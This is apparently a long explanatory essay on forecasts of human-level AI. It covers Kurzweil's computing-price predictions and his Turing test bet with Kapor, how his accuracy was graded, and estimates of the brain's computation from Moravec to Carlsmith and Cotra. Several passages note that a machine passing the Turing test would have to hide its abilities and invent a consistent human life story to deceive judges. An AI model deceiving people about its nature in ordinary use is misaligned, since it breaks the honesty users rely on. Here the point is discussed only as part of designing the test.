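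The 2001 essay gives two dates for when $1,000 will buy as much computing power as a human brain has. In one passage, personal computers reach that level by around 2020, and in a list of results from the formula, the date is 2023. In a timeline of Kurzweil's predictions in the German magazine Computerwoche, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2020.

Both dates were wrong. In 2023, a dollar bought half a trillion calculations a second, so $1,000 bought 5 × 10¹⁴, a fortieth of his estimate for the brain. If prices have kept falling at the same rate, $1,000 buys about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ in late 2026, or an eighth of his estimate. At that rate, it would buy the full amount in about 2030, or in about 2029 using the lower estimate of 10¹⁶.

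Even this may overstate the forecast's accuracy, because Kurzweil's chart shows the best price anyone achieved. The H100, rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s, sold for tens of thousands of dollars when his book came out. At $25,000 each, $1,000 buys only 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than a tenth of his figure. If Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ for the brain is right, however, Kurzweil's figure for $1,000 already matched the computing power of several brains by 2023.

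In his formula, Kurzweil also assumed that after 2000 computers would mostly perform the simple calculations used in neural networks, and that these would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones. He estimated that a factor of 100 made a difference of about six years, so without this assumption his date of 2023 would have been close to 2029.

His forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. He expected one to match his estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, by 2010. He was counting on IBM's Blue Gene to reach 10¹⁵ by 2005, but by October of that year it had reached only about a quarter of that. On the trend between Blue Gene/L and Summit, supercomputers passed his estimate for the brain three or four years after his deadline.

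### What he expects in 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level in 2029, by which he means that a machine will pass the Turing test. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed in 1950 that a judge should converse by text with a machine and a person without knowing which is which. If judges can't reliably pick out the machine, it passes. Kurzweil believes that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test, because the judge can switch to any subject.

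A machine at this level would be well beyond humans in many other ways. Kurzweil points out in his 2024 book that it would have to hide some of its abilities, since solving any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. He also uses the broader term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, he means a computer that can do everything a human can, only better and faster.

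Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected to get the software by reverse engineering the brain, which means working out how each region does its job and copying the method. In 2002 he said scientists had already done this for two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He thought scanners the size of blood cells would be able to travel through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years, and researchers would understand the brain's principles of operation "well within thirty years". AI Impacts notes that he never compared the speed of this work with the speed of hardware progress, so it's unclear why the software should be ready in time.

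The scanners do not exist yet, and in 2024 he expected devices of this kind in the late 2030s. He was more accurate about how machines would learn. In 2001 he wrote that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. Companies now train language models on enormous collections of text. They found the software without reverse engineering the brain, the route Kurzweil relied on, but he may turn out to be right about the date.

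The singularity is his name for a period of change so fast that people with unaided brains could not follow it. AI Impacts reconstructs his reasons for choosing 2045:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world will then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations a second, as much as all human brains together.
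3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶.
4. Each year's new machines will then have a billion times the computing power of all human brains, and this will transform human life profoundly.

The first step is still on course. At the present rate of one doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in about 2033. The third step is off course because going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s requires a doubling about every five months, far faster than anything in Kurzweil's chart. At the present rate, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ in about 2073.

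AI Impacts raises a different objection, that Kurzweil does not explain why the singularity should need a billion times human computing power. If machines equal to all human brains appear every year in the early 2030s, it is hard to see why the transformation would not come until the 2040s. This objection allows an earlier singularity as easily as a later one. Together, the two objections leave little reason to single out 2045.

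In 2024, Kurzweil redefined the Singularity as people merging with AI by connecting the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, which would expand their intelligence by a factor of millions. He kept the date of 2045 and wrote that the world was on schedule.

### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

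Turing had left open how long the test should last and how expert the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out strict terms. A committee of three, with one member from each side and a third in the middle, chooses three judges and three people to compete against the machine. Each judge interviews all four by text for two hours each, making 24 hours of interviews in all. The machine has to do two things:

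- It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- When the judges rank all four from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

A machine could therefore fool two judges and still fail because they found it the least convincing of the humans.

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argues that people draw on their bodies, senses and emotions whenever they speak about their lives. A computer has none of these, and a clever judge could expose it by asking about them. Kapor says the computer could not make up the gap by reading, because most human knowledge comes from experience and people never write most of it down. He also doubts that the brain is a computer, and points out that scientists once compared it to a telephone switchboard.

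In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) answered that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual, and that researchers could reverse engineer emotion like anything else the brain does. He set consciousness aside because the test measures only performance. He thought the point about unwritten knowledge was Kapor's best, but expected machines to learn by dealing with people and by watching them online. He added that a machine would need to be more intelligent than a person to pass, because it has to invent a human life story and keep it consistent for hours, which most people can't do.

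Kapor's argument about books looks weaker now than it did in 2002. Language models have learned mostly from text, and they can discuss pain, food or a childhood home fluently enough to convince many people. Writers evidently put more of human experience on paper than he thought. It is less clear how well such a system would do against a judge who has two hours and is trying to expose it.

The bet remains open in late 2026. In 2014 some people claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil found this unconvincing, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and predicted a long period of dubious claims. CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) mentions a newer claim, from a University of California San Diego study that reported the first empirical evidence of a modern AI system passing. That result doesn't settle the bet,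 which requires a session run by the bet's own committee.

Forecasters favour Kurzweil to win the wager. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to estimate the chance that a machine would pass under the wager's rules, and the 525 people who took part put it at 85%. One obstacle for Kurzweil is that AI companies have little reason to build a system that hides its abilities and pretends to have had a childhood, so somebody may have to prepare one specially for the test.

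### Grading the predictions

Kurzweil often says that 86% of his predictions have come true, and RIA Novosti repeated the claim in March 2026. The figure comes from his own 2010 review of 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, for a total of 127, or 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the predictions instead. He split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book into separate statements, which the volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. In the results, published in 2013, about 42% of the ratings were true or weakly true, and about as many were false or weakly false. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. About a quarter of those ratings were true or weakly true, and more than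 half were false, the lowest rating.

Part of the gap comes from who graded the predictions. If a prediction says a technology will be in common use, its author may count it as correct once the technology is on sale, while an outside grader may ask how many people use it. Kurzweil's "essentially correct" group also included predictions that came true a year or two late. But the largest difference is that his 86% covers only predictions for 2009. Those for 2019 did much worse, and the forecast for 2029 was made three times as far ahead as the ones he graded.

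Many of the predictions Armstrong counted as false could still come true. Being ten years late is a clear failure for a forecast about everyday gadgets, but it might matter less for one about human-level AI, given what others expected at the time. Kurzweil recalls that Stanford University held a conference on his prediction after 1999 and that 80% of those attending thought human-level AI would take at least a century. If it arrives in the 2030s, he will have been wrong about the year but much closer than they were.

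### Three objections

Kurzweil argued from the size of the human genome that the brain's design is simple enough to copy. The genome contains about 800 million bytes of data, but much of this is repetition. He calculated that only about 23 million bytes remain without the repetition, less than Microsoft Word took up. The brain's connections hold about a million times more information, so most of that information must come from random growth and experience.

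PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota Morris, attacked this reasoning in 2010. He argued that the genome specifies proteins rather than describing a brain, and that the brain emerges as billions of cells divide, move and signal to one another. Nobody could work out the result from the sequence without understanding those interactions. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He used it only to set an upper limit on the information in the design, and expected researchers to learn the design by studying brains.

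The reply is fair, but it makes the number much less persuasive. A short description can be very hard to find, and the genome is short partly because a living cell already has the machinery to use it. Recent AI supports Kurzweil better. The code that defines a large neural network is short, and nearly all of the trained network's complexity comes from training, which is roughly what he said about the brain.

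In a 2011 article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that human-level software would require a deep understanding of how the mind works, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. He argued that the more scientists learn about a complicated natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need, so progress slows. Allen called this the complexity brake. Kurzweil answered that the brain repeats the same patterns of circuitry many times, so researchers don't have to understand each part separately.

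AI Impacts regards this as one of the main disagreements and thinks that settling it would take better measures of progress in neuroscience. So far, Allen has the better case about neuroscience, since nobody has reverse engineered a human brain. His assumption that engineers would first need to understand the brain is weaker, because they have built systems that write, program and solve mathematical problems while knowing little about how either the brain or those systems do it.

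Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist, disputed Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power in the 2015 essay mentioned earlier. Kurzweil counts one calculation each time a signal crosses a connection. Dettmers argued that a lot of computation also happens inside each neuron, whose branches filter and combine signals before it fires, so a single neuron resembles a small neural network. He estimated that the whole brain performs about 10²¹ operations a second, 50,000 times Kurzweil's figure, and concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely.

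Kurzweil had argued in 2001 that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and has nothing to do with processing information. He also said that a much higher estimate would delay his dates by only a few years. At a doubling every 16 months, a factor of 50,000 takes about 21 years, which would move the $1,000 brain from 2030 to about 2051. That is more than a few years but still well within the century, so Dettmers also needs his other argument, that computers will stop improving at anything like the old rate. His estimate matters for human-level AI only if a program has to reproduce what goes on inside neurons, and Watts's results on hearing suggest it may not have to.

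### His position in 2026

Kurzweil still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity in 2045, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported in September 2026 (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*). In November, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted him as saying "We created that" when discussing merging with machines, which he sees as people extending their own minds.

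Kurzweil made his firmest prediction in April, at the HumanX conference in San Francisco. 이 (2026), in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, an article in a South Korean newspaper, reported him saying that the definition of AGI may be vague but that AGI will certainly arrive by 2029. The vagueness makes the prediction hard to test. CounterPunch lists Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, among those who think AGI already exists, while others apply much stricter definitions. Kurzweil is writing his next book, which he plans to publish in 2029 under a title that translates as "AGI Has Arrived!"

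## The brain's computation estimated in detail, 2008 to 2020

The estimates of Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Dettmers range from 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ operations a second. AI Impacts (2015) collected other published estimates as high as 10²⁸ FLOP/s, but did not find all of them credible even at first sight. Much of this spread comes from different assumptions about how much of the brain's biology a computer has to reproduce, a question the early forecasters had dealt with quickly.

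### Copying a brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked what it would take to copy a particular person's brain into a computer. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it. If the model were faithful enough, it would behave essentially the same way as the original. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007.

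A simulation, in their terms, reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process behind them. How much computation that takes depends on how finely the emulation follows the process. The report lists eleven levels of detail, and these are five of them:

| Level | What the program keeps track of | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year $1 million buys the speed |
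|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Average activity of 100 million groups | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 to 2023 |
| Spiking neurons | When each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in 10¹⁵ small compartments | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Metabolome | The above, plus the concentrations of about 100 chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 to 2087 |
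| Single molecules | The position and motion of 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 to 2201 |

Each speed is roughly the number of things to track, times the FLOP needed to update one of them, times the number of updates per second. For groups of neurons, that is 10¹³ connections × 1 FLOP × 100 updates per second, or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith noticed that the row for spiking neurons lists 10¹⁸, although its inputs multiply to 10¹⁹. This tenfold difference hardly matters in a table that covers 28 powers of ten.

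The later year in each pair is based on computing power per dollar growing tenfold every 6.4 years, the past trend for ordinary computers, and the earlier year on tenfold growth every 3.7 years, the trend for supercomputers. The earlier dates are too early because they start from Roadrunner, which reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 but cost about $100 million by the report's own estimate. For a buyer with $1 million, they should all be about seven years later, which moves the date for spiking neurons from 2019 to about 2026. Even 2026 looks optimistic, because $1 million buys 40 H100 chips at $25,000 each, with a combined rating of about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a twenty-fifth of the target.

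In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that an emulation would need a level of detail between spiking neurons and the metabolome, which would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two expected less detail to be enough, and two thought that researchers might have to model proteins, at least at first. These are the opinions of experts with an unusual interest in brain emulation, and the majority's range still spans a factor of ten million.

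The plan depends on there being a level below which the details stop mattering. An emulator can ignore the exact current in each wire of a computer, for example, because what a program does depends on the logic of the circuits. Turbulent fluids have no such level, since small eddies keep changing the large ones. If the brain resembled a turbulent fluid in this respect, emulation would be infeasible.

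Emulating a brain is also a different goal from matching its abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom saw an advantage in not having to understand how thinking works. An emulation team would need a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. But a team that doesn't know what the parts are for must copy everything that might matter, which takes more computation. It must also preserve one person's memories and skills, which a machine built to do the same jobs doesn't need. Sandberg and Bostrom expected later emulations to need less detail than the first, once researchers learned what they could leave out. The report's figures are therefore a poor guide to the computing power that human-level AI requires.

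Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who has long worked on emulation, had a more basic complaint. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said that the people involved largely agreed the workshop's report was not a real roadmap. It dealt almost entirely with recording the brain's structure and did not explain how researchers would work out what an unknown component does, which engineers call system identification. Until somebody can do this for neurons, there is no principled way to choose a row in the table. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which relies mainly on a 2025 report on the state of the field, still treats scanning as only one of two largely independent problems.

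### Counting messages

Large computers often spend more time and energy moving data than doing arithmetic. The problem gets worse as they grow, because the number of links needed for all the processors to communicate quickly rises faster than the number of processors. The brain may have the same problem, since it devotes a substantial part of its mass and energy to sending signals over long distances.

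For this reason, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures the brain in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The unit comes from Graph 500, a test for supercomputers. The computer builds a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges. Then it picks a starting point and follows the links outwards to the rest of the network, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. A brain can't take the test, but it is already a network, with neurons for points and synapses for links. Each spike that arrives at a synapse counts as one link followed:

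1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes a second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best computer on this test in November 2014 was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, with 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. The brain was therefore about 1 to 30 times as powerful as Sequoia.

A billion TEPS cost about $0.26 an hour at the time, so matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. To compete with a person paid $100 an hour, the price had to fall by a factor of between 47 and 1,700. AI Impacts guessed that prices fell tenfold every four years, which meant the hardware would reach that price in seven to thirteen years, or roughly 2022 to 2028. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, calls the rate of improvement a "fairly wild guess". She calculated that, on Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates, a brain's worth of computing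 either had already reached $100 an hour or would do so in about four years, so the estimate from communication gave the latest date of the three.

AI Impacts considered this a relatively independent check on estimates that count operations. It does measure a different ability of the computer, but its figure for the brain comes from multiplying synapses by firing rate, as Bostrom and Kurzweil had done, so an error in either number would affect all three estimates. It also leaves out any communication inside a neuron and relies on the assumption that following one link can stand in for one spike.

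### From spikes to FLOP

Carlsmith examined the biology in much more detail for his 2020 report. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much computation would be enough to match the brain. He gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities.

He doesn't try to model everything inside a cell, because a process there can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that gets those signals right can therefore leave out or summarise the rest of the cell's chemistry. He divides the signalling into three parts: ordinary signals between neurons, learning, and everything else.

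For ordinary signals, he starts with the same multiplication as AI Impacts. He multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by the 0.1 to 1 spike each receives per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

The firing rate he uses is far below Bostrom's 100 spikes a second or Kurzweil's 200. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain doesn't have the energy for them all to do so. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 a second more than the whole body. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex was 0.16. Recordings tend to give higher rates, possibly because electrodes miss the less active cells. At one spike a second, Bostrom's upper bound falls from 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, and Kurzweil's figure falls from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴.

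The next step is to estimate how much computation each spike requires. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by the synaptic weight, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. There is no multiplication because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition doesn't need to be very precise either. Studies suggest that a synapse stores only a few bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, instead of the 32-bit numbers used in a standard FLOP.

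At real synapses, some spikes fail to release any chemical, apparently at random, and the effect of a spike that does release it rises and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated 40 FLOP per spike for that rise and fall alone. Carlsmith uses a high figure of 100 FLOP to cover this with some margin. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, processing signals at synapses takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

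### Deciding when to fire

Each neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. This looks like a minor expense, as there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. But a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second or less, while a program may have to check a thousand times a second whether a neuron should fire. The two effects roughly cancel, so the cost depends on how complicated each check is. Carlsmith compares several models, each scaled up to 10¹¹ neurons:

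| Model of one neuron | Computation | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| The simple unit in most artificial neural networks | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 13 FLOP every 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, a classic model of the currents through a neuron's membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| The deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 10⁷ FLOP every 1 ms | 10²¹ |
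| A detailed simulation of the neuron's branches | perhaps 10¹⁰ FLOP every 1 ms | perhaps 10²⁴ |

He thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model already has more detail than the task requires. Simple models predict the behavior of real neurons fairly well in some conditions. One predicted the spikes in part of a rat's hippocampus with about 95% accuracy while the rat performed a memory task. In other cases, the biology is a roundabout way of doing something simple. Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and researchers think the elaborate currents in its branches compute logarithms, a multiplication and an addition, which a computer could do directly.

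The evidence has large gaps, though. Many of the experiments used neurons in a dish, and some injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the neuron's branches. It is also unclear how accurate a model's predictions have to be. A program could predict the rhythm and volume of a conversation quite well without being able to produce a meaningful sentence, and a model of a neuron might similarly predict its activity well but leave out what matters. Neuroscientists mostly don't know what a given circuit is for, so they can't test whether a model does the circuit's job.

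The worm *C. elegans* is a good reason for caution. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers lack measurements of what the worm's neurons do, which seems to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and they lack the same measurements for humans.

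### How much happens inside a neuron

The largest uncertainty about firing concerns the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. Inputs to the same branch can strengthen or weaken one another, and a branch can produce spikes of its own. The simplest models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry each input to the cell body. One set of recordings from live animals found five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body. Spikes use energy, so if that result is typical, the dendritic spikes probably do something useful.

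The most striking evidence for a high estimate comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The networks had to predict the neuron's spikes and voltage from the same inputs, with millisecond precision. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded, accounting for about 95% of the variation in voltage.

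Carlsmith worked out that this network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity:

2 × 10⁷ FLOP × 1,000 milliseconds × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

The result is twice Dettmers's estimate and about two million times Carlsmith's own central figure. Most of the difficulty in reproducing the neuron's behavior came from one type of receptor, NMDA, whose effect lasts unusually long and depends on the voltage already present. When Beniaguev's team removed it from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer could reproduce the neuron's behavior.

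The brain may need less than 10²¹ FLOP/s, for several reasons. Beniaguev's team thought that a smaller network could probably do the same job. The network also had to reproduce exact voltages, which other neurons never receive. And predicting a system can take far more computation than the system can usefully perform. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, though a hurricane can't be used as a supercomputer. Beniaguev's team proposed testing the estimate directly by teaching a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of that size can. Success would be very strong evidence for the higher figure, but Paul Christiano, who advised on the report, was very sceptical that the test would succeed.

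Dario Amodei, another adviser on the project, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, offered a general argument that dendrites can't add much. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding one input takes 1 FLOP, and the final step of turning the sum into an output takes 10. A model without dendrites then uses 1,010 FLOP. Now divide the inputs among ten branches of 100, let each branch transform its own sum, and combine the ten results in the cell body:

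10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The extra computation is about 11%. The inputs join in a tree, which can't have more junctions than inputs, so even the most elaborate tree would multiply the computation by only about 11.

A weakness of this argument is that it compares the dendrites with a model that processes every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts only the spikes that arrive. If a program had to update 100 or 1,000 junctions in every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not spikes arrived, the total could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000. He points out that most models of dendrites use far fewer junctions, and that a program might not need to update them so often. The tree argument makes 10²¹ look unlikely for the dendrites, but it doesn't rule out 10¹⁸.

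### Learning, chemicals and glia

In a shorter account of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith calls learning a significant source of uncertainty. A program has to adjust synaptic weights as well as use them, and some models of how it should do so require a lot of computation. But many of the changes are slow, so a program could make them less often than it processes spikes. He thinks several plausible models of learning fit within the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

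The rest of the signalling includes drifting chemicals, direct electrical contacts between neurons, and possibly signalling by glia, the brain's other cells, which are about as numerous as neurons. Glia may help process information, though biologists long thought they mainly kept the brain running.

These mechanisms could be essential to thinking and still add little to the total. Modeling a chemical that drifts slowly through a region and affects thousands of synapses takes far less computation than modeling the signals that pass through those synapses in the meantime. Glia would need to be much more complicated than neurons to raise the total much. There are about as many glia as neurons, so giving each glial cell as much computation as a neuron's firing decisions would only double that part of the estimate. This argument is reasonable for the mechanisms biologists know of, but it can't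 cover any they have yet to discover.

### Scaling up from vision

Moravec had started with a part of the brain whose work computer programs could already do, then scaled up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method, and he tried it with the retina and the visual cortex.

Moravec estimated 10⁹ calculations a second for the retina by assuming that it only detects edges and movement. Later research showed that the retina also anticipates motion, signals when something expected is missing and adapts to changes in light. Deep networks predict the retina's output on natural images better than simpler models do, but Carlsmith estimates that they would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina.

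The brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, volume, mass or energy use:

| Estimate for the retina | Retina | Whole brain (× 10³ to 10⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Deep networks | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |

If the retina needs as much computation as the deep networks that model it, then one retina needs as much as the mechanistic method's lowest estimate for the entire brain, and that estimate must be too low. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence. Researchers designed these networks to predict accurately, not to use little computation, and nobody has shown that the retina's function requires so many operations.

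For the visual cortex, he used EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so running it at their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s.

That answer assumes that the visual cortex only has to sort photographs as well as EfficientNet-B2 does. The cortex also helps to guide movement, predict what will happen next and learn. The networks of 2020 also made mistakes that people don't, such as misreading a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. An estimate has to allow for both differences, and the size of each allowance is largely guesswork. Carlsmith took the exercise as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much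 too low.

### The energy limit

Physics offers a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, E comes to 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so the number of bits it can erase each second is at most:

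20 ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

Sandberg made the same calculation in 2016 and got 1.6 × 10²², because he used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which is less than half the standard value at body temperature.

Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s also requires assuming that a computer needs no more than one FLOP to replace each bit the brain erases. One FLOP seems more than enough, since it involves many simpler logical steps. But Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for steps that erase nothing, so in theory the brain could do some of its computing without using energy. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident of it.

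The limit helps in judging the higher estimates. Emulating the brain at the level of the metabolome would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, over a thousand times the number of bits the brain has energy to erase each second. Most of those operations would reproduce chemistry, and very few could correspond to information the brain is processing. The figure of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s from Beniaguev's network is just within the limit. If each of those operations stood for a bit erased in the brain, neurons would have to work at nearly the best efficiency that physics allows. A 1998 study estimated that cells and synapses use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times the minimum energy. Dividing the limit by those factors gives between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ bits a second, which is inside the mechanistic range, though the match is rough and may be partly luck.

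Carlsmith's remaining method estimates the brain's computation from its internal communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts had found that supercomputers deliver about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, its TEPS score would correspond to between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no particular reason to expect the brain to share this ratio, and Carlsmith did not vet the estimate.

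### How much is probably enough

Carlsmith concluded that, more likely than not, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These were his personal judgements, and he stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter.

He found the arguments for numbers below the mechanistic range more convincing than those for numbers above it. Neurons are noisy, and many do much the same thing, so a program might replace whole groups at once, as Moravec and Bostrom had supposed. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that control the stomach's muscles, and very different combinations of synapse strengths produce almost the same rhythm, so a model of that circuit evidently doesn't need to get each synapse right. Evolution was also limited to living cells and a small supply of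 energy, and it could never start again with a better design, so engineers may find methods that need less computation.

The estimate could also be too low. Dendrites may add to the computation, exact timing may matter more than most models assume, and neurons may fire more often than Lennie calculated. An average of 10 spikes a second would raise the top of the range to 10¹⁸. Updating every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would do the same at one FLOP per update, and could raise it well beyond that if each update took more.

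Experts disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and want evidence that it leaves out something important. Others start with the full complexity of a living cell and want evidence before they leave out any detail. There isn't enough data to satisfy either group, so both tend to stay close to their original views. Carlsmith also admits that people who favoured low numbers may have been over-represented among those he spoke to.

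His central figure is ten times Moravec's and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. This only weakly confirms the earlier estimates, because his main method uses the same multiplication of synapses by firing rate. If that approach is mistaken, so are all the estimates that use it. He improved on the earlier estimates mainly by correcting the firing rate, allowing for more complicated neurons and checking the result against the energy limit.

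The remaining uncertainty greatly affects forecast dates. Going from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ takes about 20 doublings of computing power, or about 27 years at Kurzweil's recent rate of one doubling every 16 months.

### Memory, wiring and software

These figures leave out memory and wiring, which are serious constraints in practice. An H100 runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, matching Carlsmith's central figure, but has only 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per synapse, the brain's synaptic weights would take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes, so storing them all would take at least 1,250 of these chips. The chips would also have to exchange data constantly. The brain largely avoids this problem because it stores its memories in the same connections that do the computing.

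Software is the larger obstacle. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, the world's fastest computer has been fast enough since 2008. By 2020, ten Nvidia V100 chips could provide that speed for about $100,000. Researchers at the time had no program that would have made either machine a human-level AI. Carlsmith did not estimate how hard such a program would be to create, but his colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures to estimate how much computation training one might take.

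## From running a brain to training one: the biological anchors forecast, 2020 to 2026

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil forecast when a computer would be fast enough to run a human-level program. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked instead when an AI developer could afford the much larger computation needed to train one.

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra meant a system that could raise economic growth about tenfold. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, describes AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Cotra thought a transformative system would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, so her target is close to human-level AI.

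Her model first sets the size of the network from Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. It then uses a biological anchor, such as the computation of a human lifetime, to estimate the training compute needed with 2020 methods. Finally, it projects falling prices, better algorithms and rising budgets to estimate the year when somebody could afford the training. Two of her six anchors skip the first step and estimate the training compute directly.

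### A lifetime of learning

The simplest anchor counts everything a brain computes while a person grows up and learns. Cotra allowed about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for an intelligent person to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

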